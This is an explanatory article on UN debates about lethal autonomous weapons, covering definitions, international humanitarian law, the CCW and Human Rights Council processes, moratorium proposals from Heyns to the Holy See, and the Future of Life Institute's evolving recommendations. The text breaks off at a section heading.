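# A UN moratorium on autonomous weapons: the proposals, the Future of Life Institute's recommendations and the objections

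## Autonomous weapons and the UN bodies that discuss them

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, uses sensor data to select and attack targets without further human intervention. UN documents often call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS), while campaigners prefer "killer robots". Since 2013, UN experts, campaigners, churches and AI researchers have asked states to stop developing or using them, either temporarily or permanently. Major military powers, including the United States and Russia, oppose negotiations on a binding treaty. Most of the dispute has taken place in Geneva, under a convention whose members decide by consensus.

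Autonomous weapons need not be new or intelligent. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), counts landmines as an unsophisticated kind because a mine reacts to whatever sets it off and no person chooses the victim. AI widens the range of things a weapon can recognise, and Sari (2026) expects it to spread autonomous targeting to more kinds of targets and places, including places where civilians live.

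### From detecting a target to attacking it

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) divides military targeting into four phases: commanders set goals, staff identify targets and choose the means of attack, forces find and strike the targets, and analysts assess the damage. Autonomous weapons operate only in the third phase.

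In that phase, the weapon's sensors pick up a signal such as heat, movement, shape, sound or a radar emission. Its software compares the signal with a "target profile", a general description stored in advance, such as the infrared signature and typical speed of a type of military vehicle. If the two match, the weapon has selected a target and attacks it. People wrote the profile and a person switched the weapon on, which is why the ICRC insists that the decision to attack always belongs to a human. But that person did not choose the specific target and could not have known beforehand exactly what would trigger the strike, or when or where it would happen.

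How much a person can still do depends on where he or she stands in the sequence:

- **Approving each attack.** The system detects and tracks, but nothing fires until an operator agrees. People in the field call this a human "in the loop".
- **Supervising.** The system fires by itself unless an operator stops it (a human "on the loop").
- **Absent after launch.** Nobody intervenes between activation and strike (a human "out of the loop").

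The same equipment can operate under different levels of human control. The US Patriot air-defence missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator must order the system to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which it engages the selected target independently. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun on US warships, can shoot at incoming missiles and aircraft automatically while sailors stand by to take over. Klare (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War*, gives Israel's Harpy as one of the few weapons that search for targets. The Harpy is a drone that can circle over an area for several hours, looking for enemy radars to destroy. Weapons that circle until they find or are given a target, and then dive into it, are called loitering munitions.

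A supervised weapon still counts as autonomous on most definitions. The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator", and a Phalanx can do this even while sailors are watching it. This definition is sensible because a supervisor needs time and information to decide whether to stop an attack, and may have very little of either when a missile is a few seconds away.

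Militaries have so far kept their use of autonomous weapons within fairly tight limits. According to the ICRC, they typically use them against missiles, radars, warships and other plainly military objects, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with a human supervisor (mines are the main exception). The ICRC worries that these limits are loosening as armies buy loitering munitions, develop swarms and bring AI into targeting. It is hard to establish how far they have loosened. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing from the main campaigning coalition, Stop Killer Robots, says that autonomous weapons have reached the battlefield in Ukraine. An undated page of the coalition's *Frequently asked questions*, however, mentions no verified use of a weapon that picks its target, time and place without human approval. The page may be out of date, but some of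 the discrepancy comes from disagreement over what counts as an autonomous weapon.

### Drones, AI that suggests targets, and autonomous weapons

News reports often confuse three technologies that diplomats at the UN talks distinguish. A remotely piloted drone, such as the US Reaper, has nobody on board, but a crew elsewhere flies it over a data link, watches its camera feed and decides when to fire. People therefore still choose the target. The Future of Life Institute (2024) makes this point on the first page of its guide for diplomats, presumably because many people get it wrong.

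Other AI systems, which militaries call decision support systems, only inform a human decision. They sift phone records, images and other intelligence to flag objects, predict movements or nominate people as targets. According to press reports described by Blanchard and Bruun, Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system uses mobile phone location data to alert operators when a person already on a target list reaches a particular place. Somebody must then decide whether to attack, a step that an autonomous weapon such as the Harpy does not require.

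An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will strike the civilian unless something prevents the attack, whereas the same mistake by a decision support system causes harm only if a person acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun warn that this person may be a weak safeguard, because people tend to trust a computer's output and may come to approve whatever it recommends. A hurried officer who accepts every suggestion adds little protection. Even so, the Geneva talks concern autonomous weapons, and a treaty limited to them would leave systems that suggest targets to the ordinary laws of war.

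### The law that already applies

Those laws are called international humanitarian law (IHL), and they bind every side in an armed conflict whatever weapon it uses. The duty of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates; it does not require an army to use the least force necessary to achieve its aim. The duty of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do what is feasible to check the target, choose methods that spare civilians, and call off the attack if it proves unlawful. IHL also bans some weapons outright, including any that users cannot direct at a specific military objective. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires parties to the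 protocol to check the legality of each new weapon, which is called a weapons review.

All this takes human judgement, which people using an autonomous weapon must exercise early. In the ICRC's reading, a commander must judge when activating the weapon whether every strike it might make will be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole time it is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. This is manageable when the target is a warship, which stays a military objective from one hour to the next, but harder when it is a soldier, who may surrender or be wounded before the weapon arrives and would then have legal protection. This is the legal reason for the demand to ban anti-personnel autonomous weapons, meaning those designed or used to target people rather than objects such as vehicles, missiles or radars.

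### Kinds of international rule

Proposals for new rules differ in how long the rules would last and whether they would be legally binding. A moratorium suspends listed activities, such as production or use, for a fixed time or until states agree on rules, and states can lift it without amending a treaty. A prohibition, or ban, has no end date. "Legally binding instrument" is UN language for a treaty or protocol, which obliges only the states that join it. A political declaration is a public promise, and a government that breaks it damages its reputation but violates no law. The 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons is a binding prohibition, while the US-led declaration of 2023 on responsible military use of AI is a political commitment. A moratorium can be either binding or political, since governments may write one into a treaty or each announce their own.

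Many states now favour a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the use of the others. Much of the drafting concerns "meaningful human control", the disputed standard for how much a person must understand, decide and be able to stop when a weapon is used. Supporters of a treaty tend to treat such control as a legal requirement. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that the United States regards human control and judgement as useful guidance for complying with international humanitarian law, but denies that existing law requires them.

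### What each UN body can do

The Human Rights Council, a body of 47 states in Geneva, can commission studies, pass resolutions and appoint independent experts known as special rapporteurs. It cannot make weapons law, and its resolutions are not binding. Its influence comes from bringing subjects to governments' attention, as it did early on with autonomous weapons. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, asked states to declare national moratoria on what he called lethal autonomous robotics. According to *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025), Brazil and France suggested later that year taking the matter to a disarmament forum, and governments agreed. The Council still has a role because human rights law covers the use of these weapons outside war, such as in policing.

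They chose the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 states parties, as the forum. The convention is a framework, and its specific rules are in five protocols. Four restrict or prohibit mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and weapons that injure with fragments invisible to x-rays. The fifth covers explosive remnants of war. The parties could add a protocol on autonomous weapons, which would legally bind every state that accepted it. However, they decide by consensus, so a single determined government can block a decision. Stop Killer Robots points to Article 8 of the convention as another route, since it lets a majority of the parties have a negotiating conference convened.

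The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has done the detailed work since 2017. It is mainly a meeting of government delegations from the convention's parties, though other states, international organisations and campaigners may also attend. The GGE can discuss, draft and recommend, but only the parties to the convention can adopt a protocol. In 2019 it agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that IHL applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. Since 2024 it has worked through a "rolling text", a draft that the chair revises as delegations find common ground. Its discussions centre on IHL and mostly leave policing, the spread of weapons to armed groups and the risk of accidental escalation to others.

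The General Assembly in New York discusses those wider questions. All 193 UN members have one vote each, and no single state can block a resolution. The latest resolution on autonomous weapons received 163 votes in favour in October 2026 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Such resolutions are recommendations, so the Assembly cannot use them to impose weapons rules on a state that rejects them. It can convene treaty negotiations, as it did for the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. Bruun and colleagues found that in 2025 most governments still considered the CCW the most suitable forum, at least for now, and saw the New York meetings as a complement to it.

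### Who is pressing for new rules

Four actors outside the national delegations recur throughout the debate. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US non-profit that works on large-scale risks from advanced technology, especially AI, and lobbies governments for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots, formerly the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, is an international coalition of non-governmental organisations that has called for a ban since 2013 and now wants negotiations to start without further delay. The ICRC, a humanitarian organisation based in Geneva, works to protect people in armed conflict and to strengthen IHL, so governments that disagree with its proposals still have to answer its legal arguments. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, can publish reports and appeal to governments but cannot bind them. UNODA's *What are LAWS?*, a page from the UN's disarmament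 office, dates his call for a prohibition to 2018 and records the 2026 deadline he later proposed for a treaty.

States will miss that deadline. On 21 November 2026, the CCW's review conference gave the GGE two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The parties have put off deciding until the drafting is over whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

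## The case for a moratorium

While the GGE drafts its instrument, states can build, buy and use autonomous weapons, subject only to the ordinary laws of war. Supporters of a moratorium want states to stop now and negotiate during the pause. This is a more modest request than a ban because supporters can make it without having settled what the final rules should be. But they have to show why a pause is worthwhile, which is a different task from showing that the weapons are wrong.

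The fullest attempt to make the case for a moratorium is still the *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, which Heyns, a South African professor of human rights law, presented to the Human Rights Council in May 2013. His term, "lethal autonomous robotics", covers much the same weapons as those discussed in today's talks.

### Reasons for waiting

Heyns began with a problem from David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Nobody knows enough about a technology's risks to write good rules before it exists, but once it does, its owners have an interest in keeping it and rules become hard to impose. Governments that wait for evidence may therefore act too late. The problem is worse for weapons, because a state that lacks a new weapon will race to catch up with a state that has it. In 2013 Heyns believed that nobody had yet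 deployed robots with full lethal autonomy, so governments had an unusual chance to think beforehand.

Heyns's historical evidence is fairly thin. Armed forces first used aeroplanes, and later drones, only for surveillance. They ruled out attacks because of the consequences they foresaw, but changed their minds once they saw an advantage. Heyns therefore gave little weight to official statements in 2013 that governments did not envisage using autonomous weapons. Two examples cannot show that restraint always fails, and states banned blinding lasers before anyone had fully developed them. But his argument only requires that restraint fails often enough to make relying on it unwise.

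Heyns added two mechanisms that do not depend on history. Forecasts about a weapon influence how much governments invest in it, so a widespread belief that autonomous weapons are coming makes them more likely. Robotics also advances in small steps, none of which looks important enough to prompt a political decision, and Heyns feared that this "technology creep" could lead to a dangerous result that almost nobody noticed coming. Under a moratorium, a government would have to decide openly to go ahead.

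Heyns was right to worry that the moment would pass. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, writes in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology) that more than a dozen countries are developing highly capable autonomous weapons and that armies already use some in current conflicts. Scharre's *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* (2024) reports that the Ukrainian company Saker claimed in 2023 to have fielded a fully autonomous drone. A pause is now harder to obtain than in 2013, when most governments had no such weapons, because a country at war might have to give up weapons it is using.

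A second argument concerns the burden of proof, which Heyns placed on those who wish to deploy the weapons. He wanted them to justify specific uses in particular circumstances, and he accepted that some uses might pass. A system that only returns fire on a traditional battlefield might comply with the law, while one that has to distinguish a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a combatant in plain clothes might not. Under existing practice, a state reviews its own weapon and may field it unless the review finds a legal problem. Heyns pointed out that this process relies on good faith, with no outside inspection. A moratorium would instead bar the weapons unless the developer persuaded others to allow them.

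The obvious reply, which Heyns himself reported, is that delay also does harm. Robots do not kill out of revenge or panic, and they can hold their fire until someone shoots at them. If they could follow the law better than soldiers do, commanders might even have a duty to use them, much as some human rights groups have argued that armies with "smart" bombs should use those instead of less accurate ones. A pause would then lead to more deaths each year, which would also be irreversible.

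He answered that even if the weapons saved lives on average, it might be inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, in which case no technical merit could justify them. He presented this as a question for states to settle, which explains why he asked for a pause rather than a ban. His answer depends on a moral premise, and readers who see nothing special in a machine's "decision" to kill will find his burden of proof much harder to accept, since they would judge the weapons by comparing casualties.

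The remaining reason for a moratorium is that treaties take years to negotiate, and weapons programmes continue in the meantime. Heyns wanted moratoria to prevent steps that would be "difficult to reverse later" while governments, regional bodies and the UN worked out what to do.

### What Heyns asked states to do

Heyns recommended that the Human Rights Council call on all states to declare national moratoria on at least seven activities:

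- testing
- production
- assembly
- transfer
- acquisition
- deployment
- use

The words "at least" make this a minimum. The list leaves out research, apparently on purpose, since elsewhere he named research and development among the activities that arms control agreements typically restrict. He considered the freedom of scientific study a strong reason against regulating research. A rule against military research could also easily restrict civilian work, because the same robot can defuse a roadside bomb or carry a gun. But without limits on research, a state could continue it throughout the pause and be ready to build weapons as soon as the pause ended.

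It is less clear whether the moratorium would cover development. Development is not one of the seven activities, although engineers cannot take a weapon very far without testing it. *UN Special Rapporteur Calls for Moratorium on Lethal Autonomous Robots* (Wittes, 2013) reproduces the press statement Heyns issued when he presented his findings on 30 May 2013. He called for a global pause in "development and deployment" in that statement, but its list of activities left out testing. The omission may have been a slip, but it would matter in practice, because a state that could still test prototypes could bring a weapon close to production without breaking its promise.

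Each government was to announce its own moratorium. Any state could begin at once without a treaty, and no other state could veto its decision. But there would be no common text and no inspectors, and a government could withdraw its promise as easily as it had made it. Heyns saw one precedent in US Directive 3000.09 of November 2012, which he called a form of moratorium because it barred autonomous weapons that had not gone through set procedures. To make up for the lack of inspection, he asked states to disclose how they conducted weapons reviews, including how they tested robotic systems, even if they kept the results secret.

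The moratoria would end once states had established an internationally agreed framework on the future of these weapons. Heyns set no date and did not say what the framework should contain, so either a ban or a set of permissive rules would have met the condition. He asked the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights to convene a panel of specialists in fields including law, robotics, computer science, military operations, diplomacy and ethics. The panel was to take stock of the technology, judge whether existing law was adequate and propose a framework within a year. The previous special rapporteur had called for an expert group in 2010. Heyns also wanted an international body to monitor the subject afterwards, since the technology would keep changing.

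### Other designs

Three months before the report appeared, the American technology ethicist Wendell Wallach proposed a much smaller measure, a five-year moratorium on deployment by the US Department of Defense. Wallach (2013) argued in *Terminating the Terminator* that the department should have included it in its new directive. By doing so, the department would have acknowledged that this class of weapon was problematic, gained time to discuss the legal questions with allies, and shown defence contractors that they had no ready buyer.

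Wallach acknowledged weaknesses in his idea. Nobody expected autonomous weapons capable of precision targeting within five years, so the Pentagon would have been promising not to deploy something it could not yet build. He also doubted that a moratorium would reassure other countries. He put more hope in a presidential order declaring that attacks by fully autonomous weapons violate the law of war, followed by an international principle or treaty.

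*A Path Towards Reasonable Autonomous Weapons Regulation* (2019), by seven researchers in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, proposed a time-limited moratorium on the development, deployment, transfer and use of anti-personnel autonomous weapons, with possible exceptions for certain classes. This moratorium is far narrower than Heyns's because it applies only to weapons aimed at people. It would not cover navies' automatic missile defences or loitering munitions that target radars.

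In 2024 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a US research and advocacy organisation, asked for an immediate moratorium on deployment until comprehensive regulations exist. Its permanent demands included independent oversight of military AI and a UN special rapporteur on AI and human rights. It also wanted lethal autonomous weapons, including loitering missiles that use AI, to be permanently classified as weapons of mass destruction, arguing that an attacker can easily scale up their lethality.

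The most recent wording comes from a paper the Holy See submitted to the CCW review conference in November 2026. The Holy See repeated its call for "a moratorium on the development and use of LAWS", according to Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. It also proposed a specific prohibition on weapons that target human beings or can be expected to cause accidental human casualties. According to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026), the moratorium would begin immediately and last during negotiations, and the resulting treaty would contain the prohibition and regulate all other autonomous weapons.

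| Proposal | Activities suspended | Weapons covered | Duration | Who declares it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heyns, 2013 | Testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment, use | All lethal autonomous robotics | Until states agree on an international framework | Each state, at the Human Rights Council's request |
| Wallach, 2013 | Deployment | Autonomous weapons | Five years | US Department of Defense |
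| *A Path Towards Reasonable Autonomous Weapons Regulation*, 2019 | Development, deployment, transfer, use | Anti-personnel weapons, with possible exceptions | A limited period | States |
| Center for AI and Digital Policy, 2024 | Deployment | Lethal autonomous weapons | Until comprehensive regulations exist | States |
| Holy See, 2026 | Development, use | Lethal autonomous weapons | While states negotiate a treaty | States |

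The length of a moratorium affects how states negotiate. If the Pentagon had included Wallach's five-year limit in its directive of November 2012, the moratorium would have expired in November 2017, the month the GGE first met. A moratorium on Heyns's terms would still be in force and, on the current timetable, would last until at least 2028. Under a fixed term, a state that wants the weapons can wait out the talks until the term expires. If the pause lasts until there is an agreement, that state has a reason to negotiate seriously, but a state that opposes all such weapons can prolong the pause by refusing to agree. Military powers could reasonably suspect that an open-ended moratorium would become a ban that no one had negotiated.

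It is also unclear which existing weapons the broader designs would affect. Heyns listed the Phalanx, the Harpy and South Korea's border sentry robots as systems with "various degrees of autonomy", but did not say whether his moratorium would cover them. Frank Sauer wrote in the Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* that diplomats tacitly understood the debate to be mainly about future mobile weapons and only marginally about automatic defences already in service. That may be enough for a debate, but a government needs to know which weapons it must order its forces to stop using. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, raised a related objection in Lawfare's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, arguing that it would be difficult in a moratorium, as in a ban, to specify when a weapon is autonomous and when it is merely highly automated.

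### How opponents could agree on a pause

In 2013 Heyns described one camp that wanted a complete ban and another that saw the technology as a legitimate military advance that might make war more humane. Those who wanted a ban thought that robots could never comply with the law or that, even if they could, they should never have the power to kill. Heyns nevertheless found wide agreement in the field that states should proceed with caution and submit to some additional control.

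Wallach and the roboticist Ronald Arkin both supported a pause, but for different reasons. Wallach regards machines that pick targets and start attacks as *mala in se*, or evil in themselves, a term that the law of war also applies to rape and biological weapons. He wanted time to establish that nobody may use them. Arkin has worked on an "ethical governor", software meant to keep a military robot within the laws of war, and he believes that such robots might one day behave better than soldiers. He wanted a moratorium to give engineers time to make the weapons good enough to use. The title of an argument map from his university, *Ron Arkin's 2013 argument for a moratorium on deployment, but no ban* (2014), sums up his position.

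The group behind the 2019 proposal was similarly mixed. Arkin was a member, as were Russell and Toby Walsh, prominent supporters of an open letter from AI researchers urging a ban. Another member, the former US defence official Paul Scharre, has since suggested that a wholesale ban may be unrealistic. The group's paper, *A Path Towards Reasonable Autonomous Weapons Regulation*, opens by acknowledging both that the weapons pose legal, ethical and strategic problems and that AI could improve compliance with the laws of war and reduce harm to non-combatants. People who disagree about whether the benefits will outweigh the problems can still agree that armies should not deploy the weapons until the answer is known.

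This agreement covers only the next step, and it would come under strain as soon as someone produced a weapon that outperformed soldiers in tests. Arkin would presumably regard that as a reason to lift the moratorium. The test result would not answer Wallach's objection, which is that a machine cannot be responsible for its actions. The phrase "an internationally agreed framework" is useful partly because it leaves this disagreement to be settled later.

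### What became of Heyns's proposal

Twenty-four states debated the proposal at the Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013, the first time that states had discussed these weapons in an international forum. Article 36, a British organisation that belongs to the campaign for a ban, reported in *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* that Cuba and Sierra Leone supported a moratorium. Pakistan went further and wanted a pre-emptive ban like the one on blinding lasers. Only the United Kingdom rejected a moratorium outright, arguing that existing law was enough. Most other speakers expressed concern or willingness to keep talking, which placed no limits on their weapons programmes.

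The Council never issued the call for national moratoria, and the subject soon passed to disarmament diplomats, as France and Brazil had suggested. Angela Kane, then the UN's most senior disarmament official, recalls in Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) that she repeatedly urged governments to move the issue from the General Assembly's human rights committee to its disarmament committee, "where I felt it clearly belonged". Sixteen countries then spoke in that committee in favour of taking it to the CCW. France, as chair, convened a four-day informal meeting of experts in May 2014.

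The move allowed any government that disliked a moratorium to block it, because the CCW works by consensus. It also brought annual meetings instead of an independent panel with a year to report. According to Kane, few countries at the first meeting had a national policy and many had questions. These meetings led to the GGE.

Early on, states might have given up little by agreeing to a pause. According to Kane's account for the Carnegie Council, no state at the 2015 meeting said it was actively pursuing fully autonomous weapons, and only Israel and the United States explicitly kept open the option of acquiring them. Governments that have no plans for a weapon can easily promise not to deploy it. But few such governments had any reason to promise first, particularly when the two states that mattered most had declined to.

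### Why campaigners preferred a treaty

Most campaigners never made a pause their main demand. Human Rights Watch, a founding member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, called for a ban in November 2012, before Heyns reported. At the debate the following May, according to Article 36, the campaign welcomed the proposed moratorium and in the same statement asked states to negotiate a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons, with the pause as a first stage.

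Part of the reason is principle. Human Rights Watch argues that the weapons violate the Martens Clause, a longstanding rule of IHL that protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" even when no treaty covers a particular weapon. Anyone who accepts this argument has nothing left to resolve during a pause and would favor a permanent ban on development, production and use.

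Campaigners also thought a treaty would work better than a moratorium. Human Rights Watch (2020) wants clear legal obligations and a stigma strong enough to influence states that don't join the treaty. A moratorium creates less stigma because a government that declares one concedes that the weapons might prove acceptable. Heyns wanted to slow the technology down because he feared it would outpace diplomacy. Human Rights Watch shares that fear but wants to speed up the diplomacy instead.

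For a time, a quick treaty looked possible. In April 2018 the campaign told the GGE, in a statement published by Human Rights Watch (2018), that states could conclude a new CCW protocol by the end of 2019. Its list of countries in favour of a ban had just grown from 22 to 26, and the additions included China, which wanted to ban only the weapons' use. With a treaty apparently less than two years away, campaigners had little reason to spend effort on a temporary measure that had attracted two supporters in 2013. States missed the 2019 date, and the long delay since then is probably the best argument for the interim pause that campaigners did not press for.

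In *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in *Communications of the ACM* after the 2016 Geneva meeting, Wallach recommended campaigning for a broad ban with exceptions, for example for defences against unmanned missiles. Any state that wanted a further exception would have to show that it could control the weapon, and those who deployed it would be accountable. His proposal keeps Heyns's burden of proof but has no time limit.

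### Who asks for a moratorium now

In 2025 and 2026 the main supporters of new rules were asking for negotiations. Stop Killer Robots records that 42 states said in 2025 that they were ready to move towards negotiations. *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly urged states to use the November review conference to begin work on a legally binding instrument. FLI also seeks a treaty.

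The Holy See is the most prominent participant in the Geneva talks that still asks for a moratorium, though it also wants a treaty and has called for a prohibition for more than a decade. Pope Francis asked the G7 in 2024 to ban the use of these weapons, and Silverman reports that in October 2026 Pope Leo XIV urged the states about to meet in Geneva to move towards a ban. The Holy See's case for stopping in the meantime is partly moral. InfoVaticana reports its view that distinction and proportionality call for human virtues that no machine can exercise. Catholic Culture also quotes its warning that unforeseen interactions between opposing sides' algorithms could cause "a rapid and uncontrollable escalation", a concern that applies especially while states wait for a treaty. Alongside the moratorium, the Holy See has revived its 2021 proposal for an international AI organisation to supervise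 the development of such systems, somewhat like the monitoring body that Heyns wanted.

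## What the Future of Life Institute recommends

FLI wants a permanent treaty. It has not asked states for a moratorium in any of its main documents on autonomous weapons, from an open letter in 2015 to a statement in November 2026. Over those years FLI has changed its view of which weapons a treaty should ban, and it has changed its position more than once on which UN body should negotiate it.

### Letters and a pledge, 2015 to 2018

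Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh announced the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) at an AI conference in Buenos Aires on 28 July 2015. The signatories asked for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". They mainly argued that if one major military power pressed ahead with such weapons, the rest would follow in an arms race. Because the weapons need no rare materials, they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough to reach terrorists, dictators and warlords. The signatories also worried that such weapons would turn the public against AI research in general.

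FLI's 2015 open letter called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons" but did not define "offensive". The word was presumably meant to exempt automatic missile defences such as the Phalanx, but an army can use the same loitering munition to defend a border or to attack across it. FLI's later position papers drop the word.

In *Open letter on AI weapons*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2015), FLI's co-founder and chair, counted more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and 11,000 other people as signatories at the launch. Future of Life Institute (2015) gives a later tally of 20,171, including 2,981 AI or robotics researchers. FLI's title for the letter credits it to these researchers, but they made up only about one in seven signatories.

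In August 2017 Walsh released a second letter, in which the heads of AI and robotics companies implored the CCW's parties to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers" (Future of Life Institute, 2017). That wording is vague enough to cover almost any policy. In November FLI and its allies launched *Slaughterbots*, a short fictional film about cheap autonomous weapons, and Russell presented it at a campaign event during the Geneva talks. FLI wanted the film to stigmatize the weapons. In *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN* (Cussins, 2017), Tegmark credits stigma with the near absence of bioterrorism, even though some states have cheated on the biological weapons ban. FLI has since made more films and now usually calls the weapons "slaughterbots".

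In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute shifted its appeals from governments to developers. Signatories of its *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* promise not to develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons, and not to support anyone who does. They also call for strong international norms, regulations and laws. Conn (2018) reports in *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* that more than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed by the launch, including Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. Conn explains that the pledge does not cover drones under human control or systems that only defend against other weapons.

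The pledge is the closest FLI has come to a moratorium. The signatories adopted it because laws against autonomous weapons were "absent". It covers development, which Heyns's list of seven activities left out. But it does not bind any state, it has no end date, and nobody checks whether the signatories keep it.

A month later, at the CCW meeting in Geneva, an FLI representative read out the 2015 letter with its call for a ban, but asked states only to begin negotiating a legally binding instrument (Future of Life Institute, *2018 Statement to United Nations on Behalf of LAWS Open Letter Signatories*, 2018). FLI also offered technical help to delegates worried about definitions.

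### The 2020 position paper

*FLI's Position on Autonomous Weapons* (Jones, 2020) is still FLI's fullest statement of its reasoning. It calls for an "outright, legally enforceable ban", negotiated by states and including "a critical mass" of the countries that lead in AI. Jones considers an enforcement mechanism ideal but judges that the biological weapons treaty has done good without one.

FLI does not object to military AI as such. Jones accepts missile defence, bomb disposal, aircraft that take off, land or refuel by themselves, systems that support human decisions, and AI that helps forces identify legitimate targets more accurately and so may reduce civilian deaths. None of these counts as an autonomous weapon in the paper, because the target is not a person or a person stays in control. Jones also exempts every system then in use in drone warfare, on the understanding that all of them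 kept a human in the loop. That is hard to reconcile with the Harpy, the radar-hunting drone that Heyns had discussed seven years earlier.

Jones doubted that the ban would come soon. The CCW had been discussing the subject since 2014 and needed unanimity, so "incremental progress at best" was the likely result. FLI therefore said it would also work for measures that fall between a ban and no rules at all:

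- **National law.** A government can legislate for the degree of human control its own forces must keep. It needs nobody's agreement, but the law binds nobody else.
- **Agreement in other forums.** A group of states can settle on a common standard outside the CCW, where opponents cannot veto it.
- **A process like the Montreux one.** Switzerland and the ICRC led the talks behind the Montreux Document of 2008, in which governments set out how existing law applies to private military companies and listed good practices, without taking on new obligations. A similar text could state the limits that existing law already places on autonomy.
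- **Weapons reviews.** Jones names these without elaborating. Parties to Additional Protocol I must already carry them out, so the gain would have to come from stricter reviews or from more states doing them.
- **Political declarations.** Governments can make these quickly, though they are not binding.

Jones covers all five recommendations in a sentence or two and does not rank them. They were meant to preserve human control in the near term while FLI and others built the political will for a treaty. An interim moratorium would have served that purpose well, but the list does not include one, which suggests that FLI either did not consider it or thought it would be no easier to get than a treaty.

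The Future of Life Institute's *A Diplomat's Guide to Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) describes the commitments in the US-led political declaration of 2023 as among the weakest on offer and criticises them for prohibiting nothing. The description is fair, but FLI had listed declarations among its own fallbacks three years earlier. The risk for FLI is that a government can use a declaration as a reason not to negotiate. Blanchard's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* describes policymakers as stuck on whether to have a treaty at all and calls for more nuance. FLI's 2020 paper allowed for more nuance than most of what it has published since.

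### From an outright ban to two tiers

By August 2024 FLI no longer described its goal as an outright ban. It told diplomats in the guide that the treaty "would likely take the form of" a two-tier approach. States would prohibit unacceptable systems, such as those that target people or operate without meaningful human control, and would limit when and where armies could use the others. That wording reads partly as a forecast, but on its current project page FLI takes the approach as its own position. It says states must ban weapons that target humans, are highly unpredictable or function beyond meaningful human control, and must regulate those that people can meaningfully control. FLI refers readers to the ICRC, which divides the weapons in much the same way.

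In some respects the new position is stricter than the old one. In 2020 a weapon fell under FLI's ban only if it attacked people *and* lacked meaningful human control. Now any one of the three faults is enough. The new ban would cover a sentry gun that fires at people under close supervision, which the old one might not have. The Harpy, which targets radars, arguably fell outside the 2020 proposal altogether. The current proposal would limit the time and area of its use, or ban it if its users could not predict or control what it did.

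The second tier also brings FLI closer to some of its early critics. CNAS, a Washington defence think tank, suggested confining autonomous weapons to a limited time or area and designing them to attack only military hardware in *Stephen Hawking Doesn't Have to Fear Killer Robots* (2015), a reply published the day after the open letter's launch. FLI now wants similar limits on the weapons it would permit, though CNAS offered them as an alternative to a ban.

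Much then depends on what meaningful human control requires. Two FLI staff members, Munro and Hehir (2026), in *Welcome back to The Autonomous Weapons Newsletter!*, deny that a "human in the loop" is enough and give four principles:

- People must make informed moral and legal assessments and take responsibility for them.
- The system must be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.
- The operation must have limits on its targets, duration, area and scale.
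- The system must not change without informed human judgement and review.

Engineers often cannot say why a neural network classified an object as it did. A strict reading of the explainability condition would therefore rule out many systems that use neural networks to recognise targets, including some with a human supervisor.

Tegmark used simpler terms in February 2026, after the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum* (2026) says that such weapons "should be prohibited by the US and globally" and that lawmakers should not leave the matter to "a company's internal policy". Tegmark also praised Anthropic and OpenAI for their stand. By April, Munro and Hehir had pointed out that OpenAI's own Pentagon contract allowed any lawful use, and that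 Anthropic did not oppose fully autonomous weapons in the future. Both facts support Tegmark's case for legislation better than his praise did. But "fully autonomous" is not one of the categories on the project page, and he did not say how a US law should define it.

### Pauses for AI models but not for weapons

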